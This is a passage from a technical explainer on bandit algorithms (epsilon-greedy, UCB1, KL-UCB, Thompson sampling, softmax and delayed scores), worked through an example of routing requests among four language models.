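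If a chooser is unsure of the gaps and halves d to be safe, the random period becomes four times as long. Guessing too high is also risky. The rule depends on c and d only through c/d², so a d that is too large has the same effect as a c that is too small. In experiments by Auer and colleagues, regret grew linearly when c was too small, and logarithmically but steeply when it was too large. If the chooser expects no gap below 0.12 and sets d to that value, the random period is about 1,400 requests, and the rule still makes about 4,100 random picks in the first 10,000 requests. The guarantee also no longer holds, because the real gap is smaller. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that the guaranteed regret is of order (K log n)/d², which is not the best possible dependence on d.

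Slivkins gives a schedule that needs neither the gaps nor the horizon:

ε_n = (K log n / n)^(1/3).

With four models, the exploration rate is about 57% at request 100, 30% at request 1,000 and 15% at request 10,000. The schedule's regret is at most of order n^(2/3) · (K log n)^(1/3) at every round n. In the running example, it would make about 2,200 random picks in the first 10,000 requests and lose about 210 successes to them. Both figures are more than twice those for a fixed 10% rate, so this schedule's advantage also appears only in longer runs.

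Experiments have not shown a clear benefit from falling rates. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) tested only fixed rates because, it reports, an earlier study by Vermorel and Mohri found no practical advantage in falling ones. This finding fits the calculations above, in which the theoretical schedules explore heavily for thousands of rounds. It doesn't rule out a benefit from a gentler decline chosen for the run at hand.

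Any decline in the exploration rate also leaves the chooser with less information about the weaker models. *Statistical Inference for Online Decision-Making* (2020) found, in a contextual setting, that a faster decline lowers the upper bound on regret but raises the upper bound on the error of the estimates. Suppose the rate at request n is 1/√n. Over 10,000 requests, the rule makes about 200 random picks, or 50 per model, and loses about 19 successes by making them. A fixed rate of 10% gives 250 picks per model and loses 95 successes. If A leads throughout, B gets only these random picks, and the standard error of its average is about 0.059 with the falling rate and 0.026 with the fixed one.

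### Exploring first and then committing

An extreme way to lower the exploration rate is to drop it from 1 straight to 0. This rule, called *explore-then-commit*, evaluates every model m times, then uses the one with the best average for all remaining requests. It is easy to run and explain.

The expected loss from exploration is m times the sum of the gaps, which is 0.38m in the running example. After that, the expected loss per request is the expected gap of the model the chooser commits to. The table gives estimates for 10,000 requests, using a normal approximation for the averages.

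| Evaluations per model | Successes lost while exploring | Chance of committing to a model other than A | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 | 34% | 190 |
| 100 | 38 | 25% | 140 |
| 200 | 76 | 16% | 135 |
| 500 | 190 | 6% | 210 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 1% | 385 |

Regret is lowest at 150 to 200 evaluations per model, even though the chooser then commits to the wrong model about one time in six. The wrong model is almost always B, which is nearly as good as A. But the mistake is permanent, so a chooser who expects far more than 10,000 requests should explore longer.

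Finding the best m from such a table requires the true success rates, but Slivkins shows how to choose m without them. After m evaluations of each model, all the averages are very likely to be within √(2 log T/m) of the true means. If they are, the model with the best average is worse than the best model by at most twice that amount. A larger m means more exploration but reduces this possible loss. Balancing the two gives an m of order (T/K)^(2/3) · (log T)^(1/3) and a regret of at most order T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3).

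The theorem does not specify the constant in m. If the constant is 1, the formula gives 386 evaluations per model for 10,000 requests, with a regret of about 175 in the running example. For 100,000 requests, it gives about 1,930 evaluations per model and a regret of about 740. Someone who already knew the success rates would stop after about 700 evaluations per model in this second case, with a regret of roughly 385.

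This 2/3 power is the same as for the falling schedule that ignores the gaps. However, explore-then-commit performs very badly at first and needs to know the horizon, while the falling schedule spreads its exploration out. *Blind Beamforming for Intelligent Reflecting Surfaces* treats exploring first as a special case of epsilon-greedy and finds that the best exploration phase lasts ε · T rounds, where ε is the best fixed rate. Exploring first therefore uses the same total amount of exploration as epsilon-greedy at that fixed rate.

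Better choices of m can't remove the weakness entirely. *On Explore-Then-Commit strategies* proves, for two arms with normally distributed rewards, that separating exploration from exploitation is necessarily suboptimal. This holds even if the chooser knows the gap and stops exploring once the data look clear enough.

In short runs, exploring first can still beat a fixed rate. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (2025) compared the two in simulated recommendation problems built from MovieLens and Netflix ratings, with 5 to 15 items and either 500 or 5,000 users. Users arrived in batches, and estimates could be updated only between batches. The explore-first rule explored throughout the first batch and then stopped exploring. For the fixed rate, the researchers used the best of five values for each problem, which gave it an advantage because the best value isn't known ahead of time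 in practice.

When the batches were equal, or when the second was the largest, exploring first had lower regret than the fixed rate in all 24 settings. When the first batch held only 2% of the users, the fixed rate did better in 7 of 12 settings. With 500 users in total, that first batch was about 10 people, too few to learn which items were good, and the explore-first rule could not recover. For anyone who scores model answers in batches, for example once a week, the first batch is likewise a good time to explore, provided it is large enough to distinguish the models.

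### Setting the rate in practice

A sensible first step is to estimate how many requests the choice will affect. If it will affect a few thousand or more, the chooser can begin with perhaps 50 evaluations of each model. This loses about 19 successes in the running example, but it prevents a single bad answer from deciding the early lead. After that, a reasonable starting exploration rate is 5% to 10%. Once the order of the models has been stable for some thousands of requests, the chooser can lower the rate to 1% or 2%.

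There are two reasons to keep the exploration rate above zero. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* mentions a common minimum, such as 10%, that guarantees enough data for later analysis. A model may also change after the rule has stopped testing it, though a fixed rate alone doesn't solve that problem. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that with plain running averages, a single change can cause a regret of at least T/8 at any fixed rate.

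The chooser can test a rate before using it on real requests by simulating the rule thousands of times with guessed success rates, including some in which the best two models are very close. *DORA Explorer* (2026), a paper on how well language models explore, reports a useful measure, the share of runs in which a rule never picks the best arm during the second half. Epsilon-greedy would hardly ever fail by this measure, because over 5,000 requests even a rate of 1% will almost certainly send a random pick to A. For this rule, it is better to count the runs in which A is not the leader at the end.

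A more elaborate approach recalculates the exploration rate as results arrive. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* does this before each batch, raising the planned rate if learning is slower than expected and lowering it if the rule has already settled on an option. This method had lower regret than the best fixed rate in all 36 settings tested, but it needs a statistical model of the rewards and a forecast of the batch sizes.

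During a live run, the main sign that the exploration rate is too low is that the leader's rivals have very few evaluations. At ε = 0.01, each rival gets about 25 random tries in 10,000 requests. Turning two of a rival's failures into successes would raise its average by 0.08, twice the gap between A and B. If a change that small would put another model in the lead, the current ranking is weak evidence of which model is best. The rate may also be too low if two copies of the rule, running on separate random halves of the traffic, settle on different leaders.

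The rate is too high when the order has been stable for a long time and the rivals are clearly behind. Suppose A has led for nearly all of 10,000 requests at ε = 0.1. D then has about 250 evaluations, and its average is about seven standard errors below A's. Its random picks account for 55 of the 95 lost successes, and more of them would add almost no information. B also has about 250 evaluations but trails A by only about 1.5 standard errors, so further tries of B would still be useful, and the rate that is too high for D is too low for B. Slivkins says the big flaw of both epsilon-greedy and exploring first is that the amount of exploration doesn't depend on the rewards observed so far.

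## Other rules for deciding which model to try next

Epsilon-greedy spreads its random picks evenly, so a poor model gets as many as one that nearly matches the leader. The rules below use the results so far to decide which model to try next. To compare them, suppose the four models have these invented records after 500 requests. A has been a little unlucky, and B leads.

| Model | Uses | Successes | Average |
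|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 31 | 0.775 |
| B | 400 | 316 | 0.790 |
| C | 40 | 28 | 0.700 |
| D | 20 | 11 | 0.550 |

With an exploration rate of 10%, epsilon-greedy sends the next request to B with probability 92.5% and to each of the others with probability 2.5%. A's average is only 0.015 below B's, about a fifth of the standard error of the difference, so A could easily be the better model. D's average is 0.24 below B's, more than two standard errors. Trying A is therefore much more useful than trying D.

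### UCB1

An upper confidence bound rule rates each model above its average so far by adding a bonus, which is larger for models with fewer evaluations. It then tries the model with the highest total. If that model is good, the choice gives good results immediately. If it isn't, the new evaluation shrinks its bonus, and the rule soon selects a different model. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty.

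The best-known version is UCB1, which Auer and colleagues introduced in the paper that also analyzed falling exploration rates. It first uses every model once. From then on, it computes an index for each model,

index = average + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the model has been used, t is the total number of requests so far and ln is the natural logarithm. It uses the model with the highest index, records the score and recomputes. With t = 500, 2 ln t is about 12.4.

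| Model | Average | Bonus | UCB1 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.775 | 0.557 | 1.332 |
| B | 0.790 | 0.176 | 0.966 |
| C | 0.700 | 0.557 | 1.257 |
| D | 0.550 | 0.788 | 1.338 |

UCB1 narrowly picks D, the weakest model, because it has the fewest evaluations. Three of the indices are above 1, the highest possible success rate.

The bonus comes from *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true mean. For *n* independent rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is too low by at least *a* is at most exp(−2*na*²), and the same limit holds for an average that is too high. After 400 evaluations, for example, the chance that the average is at least 0.1 too low is at most exp(−8), or about one in 3,000. Setting *a* to √(2 ln *t* / *n*) makes the limit 1/*t*⁴, which is about one in 60 billion at request 500.

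Auer and colleagues needed such small probabilities because their proof adds them up over all rounds and all possible numbers of uses. The proof runs as follows for model B:

1. Suppose that A's average is not too low by more than its bonus, and B's is not too high by more than its bonus. A's index is then at least 0.82, and B's is at most 0.78 plus twice its bonus.
2. UCB1 can therefore choose B only while twice B's bonus is at least 0.04, the gap between them. This means that B has had at most 8 ln t / Δ² uses.
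3. The supposition in step 1 fails so rarely that, over an unlimited run, it adds only about four expected uses of B.

The expected number of uses of each weaker model thus grows at most logarithmically, and so does the regret. UCB1 achieves this without being given the gaps or the number of requests, and it has no parameters to set if the rewards lie between 0 and 1. A cost-aware reward that can fall outside this range has to be rescaled first.

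However, UCB1 is very slow to settle on the best model when the gaps are small. At request 10,000, a model with 2,500 uses still has a bonus of 0.086, more than twice the gap between A and B. The guaranteed upper limit on uses of B is 8 ln(10,000)/0.0016, or about 46,000, which is more than the whole run.

The actual number is lower, and the chooser can estimate it. Over a long run, UCB1 keeps the four indices nearly equal, because each use of a model lowers its index. If all averages are at their true values, the indices are equal at request 10,000 when A has been used about 6,900 times, B 2,200, C 630 and D 250. The regret is then about 220, compared with 95 for epsilon-greedy with a 10% rate when A leads throughout. By request 100,000, UCB1 has the lower regret, about 540 compared with 950 for epsilon-greedy.

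A smaller bonus reduces the loss. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi write the bonus as √(α ln t / (2n)), where UCB1 has α = 4, and report that regret stays logarithmic for any α above 1, so a chooser can nearly halve UCB1's bonus and still have guaranteed logarithmic regret. In the tally above, halving the bonus gives A an index of 1.05 and D an index of 0.94, so the rule would try A.

### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

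How much exploration is unavoidable? Lai and Robbins answered this in 1985 for rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of rounds, whatever the models' success rates. This condition excludes a rule that always uses A, which does perfectly in the running example but fails wherever A is not the best. For every rule that satisfies it, the expected number of uses of a weaker model i obeys

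lim inf E[N_i(T)] / ln T ≥ 1 / kl(μ_i, μ*), as T grows without limit.

Here μ* is the success rate of the best model, and kl is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how easily data can distinguish two success rates:

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

In the long run, a rule that is reliable on every problem must use each weaker model at least about ln T divided by this divergence times. The harder it is to tell a model from the best one, the more often the rule must try it.

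The proof compares the real problem with a variant in which B succeeds slightly more than 82% of the time and is therefore the best model. In the variant, n uses of B give results typical of a 78% model with probability roughly exp(−n · kl). If the rule stopped trying B after such results, it would neglect the variant's best model. To be reliable in the variant, the rule must keep the probability of this mistake to about 1/T, so n must be at least about ln T / kl.

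For B, the divergence between 0.78 and 0.82 is about 0.00514. Since ln(10,000) is 9.21, the formula gives about 1,790 uses of B, or 72 lost successes.

| Model | Divergence from A | Uses at T = 10,000 | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.00514 | 1,790 | 72 |
| C | 0.0425 | 217 | 26 |
| D | 0.132 | 70 | 15 |

The total is about 113 lost successes. Most of them come from B, although each use of B loses the least, because telling B from A takes so many evaluations.

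The bound is asymptotic. It fixes only the rate at which the uses must eventually grow with ln T, so a rule can stay below the formula for a long time, and these figures are not a minimum for a run of 10,000 requests. The bound does not cover epsilon-greedy with a fixed rate, because that rule's regret grows in proportion to T. At a 10% rate, epsilon-greedy loses 95 successes over 10,000 requests, fewer than the 113 given by the formula, but over a million requests it loses about 9,500, while the formula gives 170.

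The bound also applies to averages over many runs. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, a UCB rule has a small chance of losing an amount proportional to the number of rounds, and this chance shrinks only as a power of that number. Rules that don't rely on knowing the length of the run in advance can do essentially no better.

### UCB1-Tuned and KL-UCB

UCB1's guarantee allows about 26 times as many uses of B as the Lai–Robbins formula. One reason is that the bonus doesn't depend on how much a model's rewards vary between 0 and 1, although a model that succeeds 80% of the time has less variable rewards than one that succeeds 50% of the time.

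Auer and colleagues proposed UCB1-Tuned, which estimates the variance of each model's rewards:

index = average + √((ln t / n) · min(1/4, V)), with V = sample variance + √(2 ln t / n).

The number 1/4 is the largest variance that a success-or-failure reward can have. V includes an allowance for uncertainty in the sample variance. In the tally above, V is greater than 1/4 for every model, so all four bonuses are the UCB1 bonuses divided by √8, or 2.83. For a model like B, the variance estimate starts to matter only after about 2,000 uses, so most of the early difference from UCB1 comes from this constant reduction in the bonus. UCB1-Tuned has no parameters to set by hand, but Auer and colleagues could not prove a limit on its regret.

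KL-UCB replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a sharper limit based on the divergence. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, define a model's index as the largest q between its average and 1 that satisfies

n · kl(average, q) ≤ ln t + c ln(ln t).

This q is the highest success rate that is still plausible given the model's record. It has no closed formula, but a program can find it quickly by trying values of q, since the left side rises steadily with q. The next table uses c = 0.

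| Model | UCB1 index | UCB1-Tuned index | KL-UCB index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.332 | 0.972 | 0.943 |
| B | 0.966 | 0.852 | 0.855 |
| C | 1.257 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| D | 1.338 | 0.829 | 0.871 |

Both newer rules pick A, the close rival with few evaluations. The KL-UCB index never goes above 1, and it takes into account that an average near 1 can be only slightly below the true value.

Garivier and Cappé proved that KL-UCB attains the Lai–Robbins rate for success-or-failure rewards. For other rewards between 0 and 1, it still has a better guarantee than UCB1, because kl(p, q) is always at least 2(p − q)², the quantity in Hoeffding's inequality. For A and B, 2(p − q)² is 0.0032 and kl(p, q) is 0.00514, so a rule based on Hoeffding's inequality would allow about 60% more uses of B than KL-UCB, even with the best possible constant.

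The only setting is c. The proof requires c = 3, but Garivier and Cappé recommend c = 0 in practice. To show that the theoretical value is a poor guide for real runs, they point to a different exploration term, 1.1 · ln t. Similar results hold for this term, but it exceeds ln t + 3 ln(ln t) only after more than 10⁵¹ rounds.

### Thompson sampling

The UCB rules are deterministic apart from ties, so the same record always produces the same choice. Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933, chooses at random. It picks each model with the probability that this model is the best, given the results so far.

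For success-or-failure rewards, the rule describes its uncertainty about each success rate with a *Beta distribution*, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its two parameters act as counts of successes and failures. The steps are:

1. Start every model at Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates as equally likely.
2. For the next request, draw one random number from each model's distribution.
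3. Use the model with the highest draw.
4. After a success, add 1 to the first parameter of that model's distribution. After a failure, add 1 to the second.

A model with S successes and F failures thus has the distribution Beta(S + 1, F + 1). In the tally, A's is Beta(32, 10) and B's is Beta(317, 85). B's distribution has a slightly higher mean, 0.789 against 0.762, but A's is three times as wide. One set of draws might be 0.81 for A, 0.79 for B, 0.66 for C and 0.58 for D, so the request would go to A. If A then succeeds, its distribution becomes Beta(33, 10).

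Over many such draws from the same record, B would have the highest value about 58% of the time, A 35%, C 6% and D less than 1%. Unlike epsilon-greedy, the rule tries A often and D hardly ever.

Thompson sampling also recovers well from a bad start. Suppose A has failed its only request and B's average has settled at 0.78. A's distribution is then Beta(1, 2), and a draw from it exceeds 0.78 with probability 0.22², or about 5%. Thompson sampling therefore tries A again about once in 20 requests, compared with once in 40 for epsilon-greedy at a 10% rate, and tries it more often as A's record improves.

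The rule had no proof of optimality for almost 80 years. The difficulty is that its draws are not optimistic. Even when A's distribution is narrow and centered on the true rate, half of the draws fall below that rate, so the UCB proof does not carry over. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, solved this by showing that the rule rarely neglects the best model for long. If A goes unused, the other models accumulate evaluations and their distributions narrow, while A's stays wide. Before long, one of A's draws is the highest. Kaufmann and colleagues then proved that, for any ε > 0, the regret is at most

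(1 + ε) · (ln T + ln ln T) · (sum of Δ_i / kl(μ_i, μ*)) + a constant.

Here ε is an arbitrary small number, not an exploration rate. Because it can be as small as we like, the regret attains the Lai–Robbins rate. The constant depends on ε and on the success rates, and it can be very large. For B with ε = 0.1, one part of the constant alone allows about 5,000 extra uses. The theorem therefore supports Thompson sampling in very long runs but guarantees little for 10,000 requests.

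Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, gave another proof of the optimal rate and showed that, whatever the gaps are, Thompson sampling's regret is at most of order √(KT ln T), the same as the best known limit for UCB1. No rule can guarantee less than order √(KT). For epsilon-greedy with a rate chosen without knowledge of the gaps, the limit grows as T^(2/3), so the advantage of Thompson sampling and UCB1 over it increases with the length of the run.

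The chooser has to set only the starting distributions. Beta(1, 1) is a safe default, but the chooser can also use earlier test results. Starting a model at Beta(8, 4) gives it seven successes and three failures in advance. A confident but wrong start can delay learning, so old results from a different kind of request should count for less than new ones. The update only handles successes and failures, so scores between 0 and 1 need a small change. The chooser can count a score of 0.7 as a success with probability 0.7 and as a failure otherwise.

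### Softmax

Softmax, also known as Boltzmann exploration, chooses at random with probabilities that rise with the averages:

probability of model i = exp(average_i / τ) / sum over all models of exp(average_j / τ).

The *temperature* τ controls how random the choice is. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* explains that a temperature of zero gives the greedy rule, and a very high one makes the rule pick all models equally often. The next table applies the formula to the tally.

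| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7% | 27.1% | 24.8% | 21.3% |
| 0.1 | 36.5% | 42.4% | 17.2% | 3.8% |
| 0.02 | 31.8% | 67.4% | 0.7% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 18.2% | 81.7% | 0.01% | practically 0 |

The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between averages, divided by the temperature. At τ = 0.1, the difference of 0.015 between A and B hardly affects the choice. At τ = 0.02, softmax gives nearly the same probabilities for A and B as Thompson sampling.

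The resemblance is a coincidence, because softmax ignores how many evaluations each average is based on. If A and B each had 40,000 evaluations, with the same averages, Thompson sampling would almost never use A, while softmax would still send it 31.8% of requests. Softmax can also make the opposite and worse error of almost never using a model that has had few evaluations. Suppose again that A has failed its only request, so its average is 0, and B's average is 0.78. At τ = 0.02, A is exp(39) times less likely than B to get a request, so in practice it never gets another one. At τ = 0.1, it gets about one request in 4,000.

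The temperature is also hard to set. Even if all four averages were exactly right, softmax would lose about 420 successes per 10,000 requests at τ = 0.1, 50 at τ = 0.02 and 7 at τ = 0.01. Low temperatures lose the least in the long run, but they make an unlucky start permanent. A suitable temperature depends on the scale of the rewards, so scores out of 100 need a temperature 100 times as high as scores out of 1.

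Lowering the temperature over time does not resolve the conflict. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if two arms have a gap of Δ, η = 1/τ must grow at least as fast as ln(tΔ²)/Δ for regret to be logarithmic, even when the averages are exactly right. But if η is greater than 2 ln t from the start, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper shows this with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a better one that gives 1 slightly more than half the time. If the better arm fails at first, its chance of another try falls so quickly that it may never get one.

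For A and B at request 10,000, the first expression is about 69, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.014, and the second is about 18, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.054. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) describes the dilemma as exploring too long or committing too early.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found a schedule that works, but it requires knowing the gap and the number of rounds. It explores almost uniformly for 16eK ln T / Δ² rounds, where e is about 2.718, and then lowers the temperature sharply. In the running example, the uniform phase would be about a million requests. This schedule never raises the temperature, although their paper states that any schedule that moves in only one direction must fail. The obstacle is instead that the chooser doesn't know the gap.

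Their better solution, *Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration*, changes the softmax rule. Softmax is equivalent to adding a random number of the same typical size to each model's average and choosing the model with the highest total. Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration divides each random number by √n, where n is the number of times that model has been evaluated, so models with few evaluations get larger random numbers. This makes it similar to Thompson sampling. Each weaker model adds regret of at most order (ln T)²/Δ, and the chooser doesn't need to know the gaps Δ or the number of rounds T.

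### Delayed and batched scores

So far, every score has arrived before the next request. In a real service, a human check may take days, and a judge may grade answers only once a night. Suppose the tally above is complete, but the next 200 requests arrive before any new score does. The table shows where each rule sends these requests and how much it loses on average compared with using A for all 200.

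| Rule | A | B | C | D | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 44 |
| UCB1-Tuned or KL-UCB | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | 70 | 116 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.02 | 64 | 135 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5 | 185 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

UCB1 keeps choosing D because nothing in D's record changes while the scores are outstanding. KL-UCB does well here only because the model it happens to repeat is the best one. The random rules spread their requests across models instead of sending so many to one. Agrawal and Goyal suggest that this may explain an experimental result in Chapelle and Li's *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, where Thompson sampling was more robust to delayed and batched scores than the other methods.

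Delays add a limited number of lost successes if they are independent of the scores. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) proved that a version of UCB1 that uses only the scores received so far has the usual bound plus an extra term. For each model, this term is the gap times the expected maximum number of its scores outstanding at once. With a delay of 200 requests, it adds at most 200 × 0.38, or 76 lost successes, however long the run is.

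UCB1 sometimes cannot avoid a loss of this kind. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) shows that with K models and a fixed delay of d rounds, UCB1 can lose an extra amount of order K · d, because it may wait out the delay separately for each model. Cycling through the remaining candidates avoids this. With a delay of 200 rounds, cycling needs about 600 requests to get 100 scores for each of four models, while UCB1 may need up to 1,200.

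A simple improvement to UCB1 is to count outstanding requests in the n used for the bonus, but not in the average. In the tally, one outstanding request lowers D's index from 1.338 to 1.319, so the next request goes to A. Joulani and colleagues also describe a method that works with any rule. The chooser stores incoming scores in a separate queue for each model. When the rule picks a model whose queue holds a score, the chooser feeds that score to the rule immediately, and the rule picks again. The chooser sends the model a real request only when its queue is empty. The rule therefore runs as if there were no delay, though the chooser may have to send many requests to one model while waiting for a score.

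When scores arrive in batches, every choice between two updates uses the same record. If scores arrived weekly, UCB1 or KL-UCB without the correction for outstanding requests would send a whole week's traffic to one model. Thompson sampling needs no such correction and can work with few updates. In *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling*, Karbasi, Mirrokni and Shadravan (2021) update the distributions only when some model's number of uses reaches the next power of two, which takes fewer than 60 updates for four models and 10,000 requests. They proved that regret still grows at the same rate as when updating after every request. In their experiments, the same number of equal-sized batches gave higher regret, because early updates help more than late ones.

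The exact timing matters less in the very long run. According to *Asymptotic Performance of Thompson Sampling in the Batched Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), Thompson sampling with normal distributions keeps logarithmic regret however the choices are divided into batches, as long as the number of batches grows faster than ln T. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a different algorithm for which a number of batches proportional to ln T is enough, and cites a proof that the number could be only slightly smaller.

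Delays do more harm when they depend on the score. A program may fail a test within seconds but need an hour to pass them all. Suppose B gets 100 new requests and fails 22, as expected. If the failures are recorded before any of the successes, B's record goes from 316 successes in 400 to 316 in 422, and its average falls from 0.790 to 0.749, below A's 0.775. Lancewicki and colleagues point out that this bias can raise one model's average while lowering another's.

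Randomizing the choice does not help, because the averages are wrong. Lancewicki and colleagues widen the confidence bounds to allow for any values the missing scores might take. With a smallest gap of 0.04, the extra regret then depends on how long 99% of the scores take to arrive, whereas it depends on the median delay when delays are unrelated to scores. If the longest delay is known, it is simpler to hold back every score until that much time has passed since the request. Early failures then enter the record together with successes from the same period, and any of the rules can use the averages as usual.

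## How epsilon-greedy compares with the other rules in experiments

Experiments can test which rule loses least over a few thousand requests, which regret bounds don't settle because they describe long runs and worst cases. But the experimental results seem to conflict. Auer and colleagues found that a well-tuned epsilon-greedy was almost always the best rule. Kuleshov and Precup, in *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, found that softmax usually beat it slightly and that both beat the UCB rules by a wide margin, except when rewards were noisy. In Sridhar and colleagues' tests of choosing among language models, epsilon-greedy lost to both Thompson sampling and a UCB rule every time. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the noise in the rewards, the number of options, and how much the experimenters knew when they set the exploration rate.

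### When the gap is known in advance

Auer and colleagues compared their falling-rate epsilon-greedy with UCB1-Tuned and with UCB2, a variant of UCB1 that keeps playing the chosen arm for longer and longer stretches. They tested seven settings, three with two arms and four with ten, in which each play ended in success or failure. They averaged the results over 100 runs of 100,000 plays each.

In this test, epsilon-greedy used information that a real chooser lacks. Its schedule needs a constant c and a lower bound d on the gap between the best two arms. Auer and colleagues set d to the true gap, then searched for a good value of c in each setting. They used one parameter value for UCB2 throughout, and UCB1-Tuned has no parameters to set.

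With this help, epsilon-greedy was almost always the best rule. The two clear exceptions both had ten arms. Auer and colleagues explain that epsilon-greedy spreads its random picks evenly across the arms, which is wasteful when several arms are weak, especially if some are much weaker than others. UCB1-Tuned performed about as well as epsilon-greedy in most settings, and UCB2 was always slightly worse than UCB1-Tuned.

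That explanation fits the first exception, where the weak arms had success rates from 0.6 to 0.8, but not the second, where all nine weak arms were equally good. A rough calculation of the successes lost by exploring all arms equally explains both. The third column of the table gives the number of evaluations per arm at which the standard error of the difference between the best two arms falls to the size of the gap between them. The fourth gives the successes lost by evaluating every arm that many times.

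| Best arm | Other arms | Evaluations per arm | Successes lost | Epsilon-greedy a clear exception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 4 | 1 | no |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 25 | 2.5 | no |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 50 | 5 | no |
| 0.9 | nine at 0.6 | 4 | 10 | no |
| 0.9 | nine at 0.8 | 25 | 22.5 | no |
| 0.9 | three each at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 | 25 | 45 | yes |
| 0.55 | nine at 0.45 | 50 | 45 | yes |
| 0.82 (running example) | 0.78, 0.70, 0.60 | 200 | 76 | not tested |

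Epsilon-greedy did worst in the two settings where exploring all options equally loses the most reward. In the first, each random pick loses more on average. In the second, success rates near one half make the rewards noisier, so the rule needs more picks. Although the running example has only four models, exploring them equally loses more reward than in any of the seven settings, because A and B are so close. Auer and colleagues' main finding is therefore probably too favorable to epsilon-greedy for choices like this.

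Their tuning would also be impossible to copy. Estimating the gap between A and B with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 3,200 evaluations of each model. By then, the gap of 0.04 is four standard errors, so the chooser already knows which model is better.

### How noise and the number of options change the ranking

Kuleshov and Precup's paper is another version of the 2014 study mentioned earlier, which tested only fixed exploration rates. They tested 12 settings, combining 2, 5, 10 or 50 arms with normally distributed rewards whose standard deviation was 0.01, 0.1 or 1. They ran each setting 1,000 times for 1,000 turns, drawing new mean rewards between 0 and 1 for each run. For each setting, they separately tuned every rule that had parameters.

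The table gives the total regret in five of the settings. The last row gives the regret that picking at random would produce, calculated from how the means were drawn.

| Rule | 10 arms, noise 0.01 | 10 arms, noise 0.1 | 10 arms, noise 1 | 5 arms, noise 1 | 50 arms, noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 4.18 | 8.24 | 87.9 | 77.4 | 107 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 8.31 | 12.9 | 102 | 71.2 | 112 |
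| UCB1-Tuned | 34.7 | 34.0 | 63.7 | 50.7 | 147 |
| UCB1 | 127 | 127 | 128 | 69.5 | 297 |
| Random choice | 409 | 409 | 409 | 333 | 480 |

At the lowest noise, one try of each arm reveals almost everything there is to learn, so the best rule is the one that stops exploring soonest. With ten arms, the mean gap is about 0.409, so trying every arm once loses 4.09 on average. Softmax lost 4.18 in the whole run. With 50 arms, trying each once loses 24.0, and softmax lost 24.3. UCB1 lost about 127 at every noise level because its bonus depends only on how often it has used each arm, so it keeps testing arms even when a single reward has already revealed their value.

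At noise 1, a single reward gives very little information about an arm, and UCB1-Tuned had the lowest regret with ten arms. Kuleshov and Precup write that softmax came second to UCB1-Tuned at this noise level with two, five and ten arms, but their totals support this only for ten. With two arms, UCB1 had the lowest regret at 20.4, compared with 32.8 for epsilon-greedy, 34.3 for UCB1-Tuned and 52.2 for softmax. With five arms, *reinforcement comparison* had the lowest regret at 46.9. This rule raises its preference for an arm when the arm's reward is above the running average of all rewards, and lowers it otherwise.

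With 50 arms the order reversed. UCB1-Tuned's regret rose from 63.7 to 147, while epsilon-greedy's rose only from 102 to 112. A run of 1,000 turns allows an average of just 20 tries per arm, and a confidence-bound rule uses many of them to rule out weak arms. With so many arms, several are usually close to the best, so a rule that settles early on a good one loses little. Epsilon-greedy's best exploration rate fell accordingly, from 0.1 with ten arms to 0.01 with 50.

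Right-or-wrong scores for models that succeed about 80% of the time have a standard deviation of about 0.4, which is between the two higher noise levels. But the size of the noise relative to the gaps between arms determines the difficulty. In Kuleshov and Precup's ten-arm problems, the best two arms are about 0.09 apart on average, so noise of 0.1 is about as large as that gap and noise of 1 is about 11 times as large. In the running example, the noise is about ten times the gap between A and B.

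The high-noise results therefore apply when answers are scored right or wrong and the models' accuracies differ by a few points. Softmax and epsilon-greedy won by large margins at low noise, which would occur, for example, if each turn produced an average score over hundreds of test questions.

Kuleshov and Precup found that only the number of arms and the variance of the rewards affected the ranking of the rules. Five reward distributions with the same mean and variance gave nearly the same results. But all their runs lasted 1,000 turns, so they did not test whether the ranking changes in longer ones. The results may therefore not carry over to the running example, where 1,000 requests are too few to tell A from B reliably.

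Neither they nor Auer and colleagues tested Thompson sampling. Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on success-or-failure rewards and report that it outperformed KL-UCB and two other rules with the best possible long-run regret. They do not name epsilon-greedy among the rules they compared it with. For choices that ignore the features of each request, the case for Thompson sampling over epsilon-greedy therefore rests on theory and indirect comparisons.

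### How much the results depend on tuning

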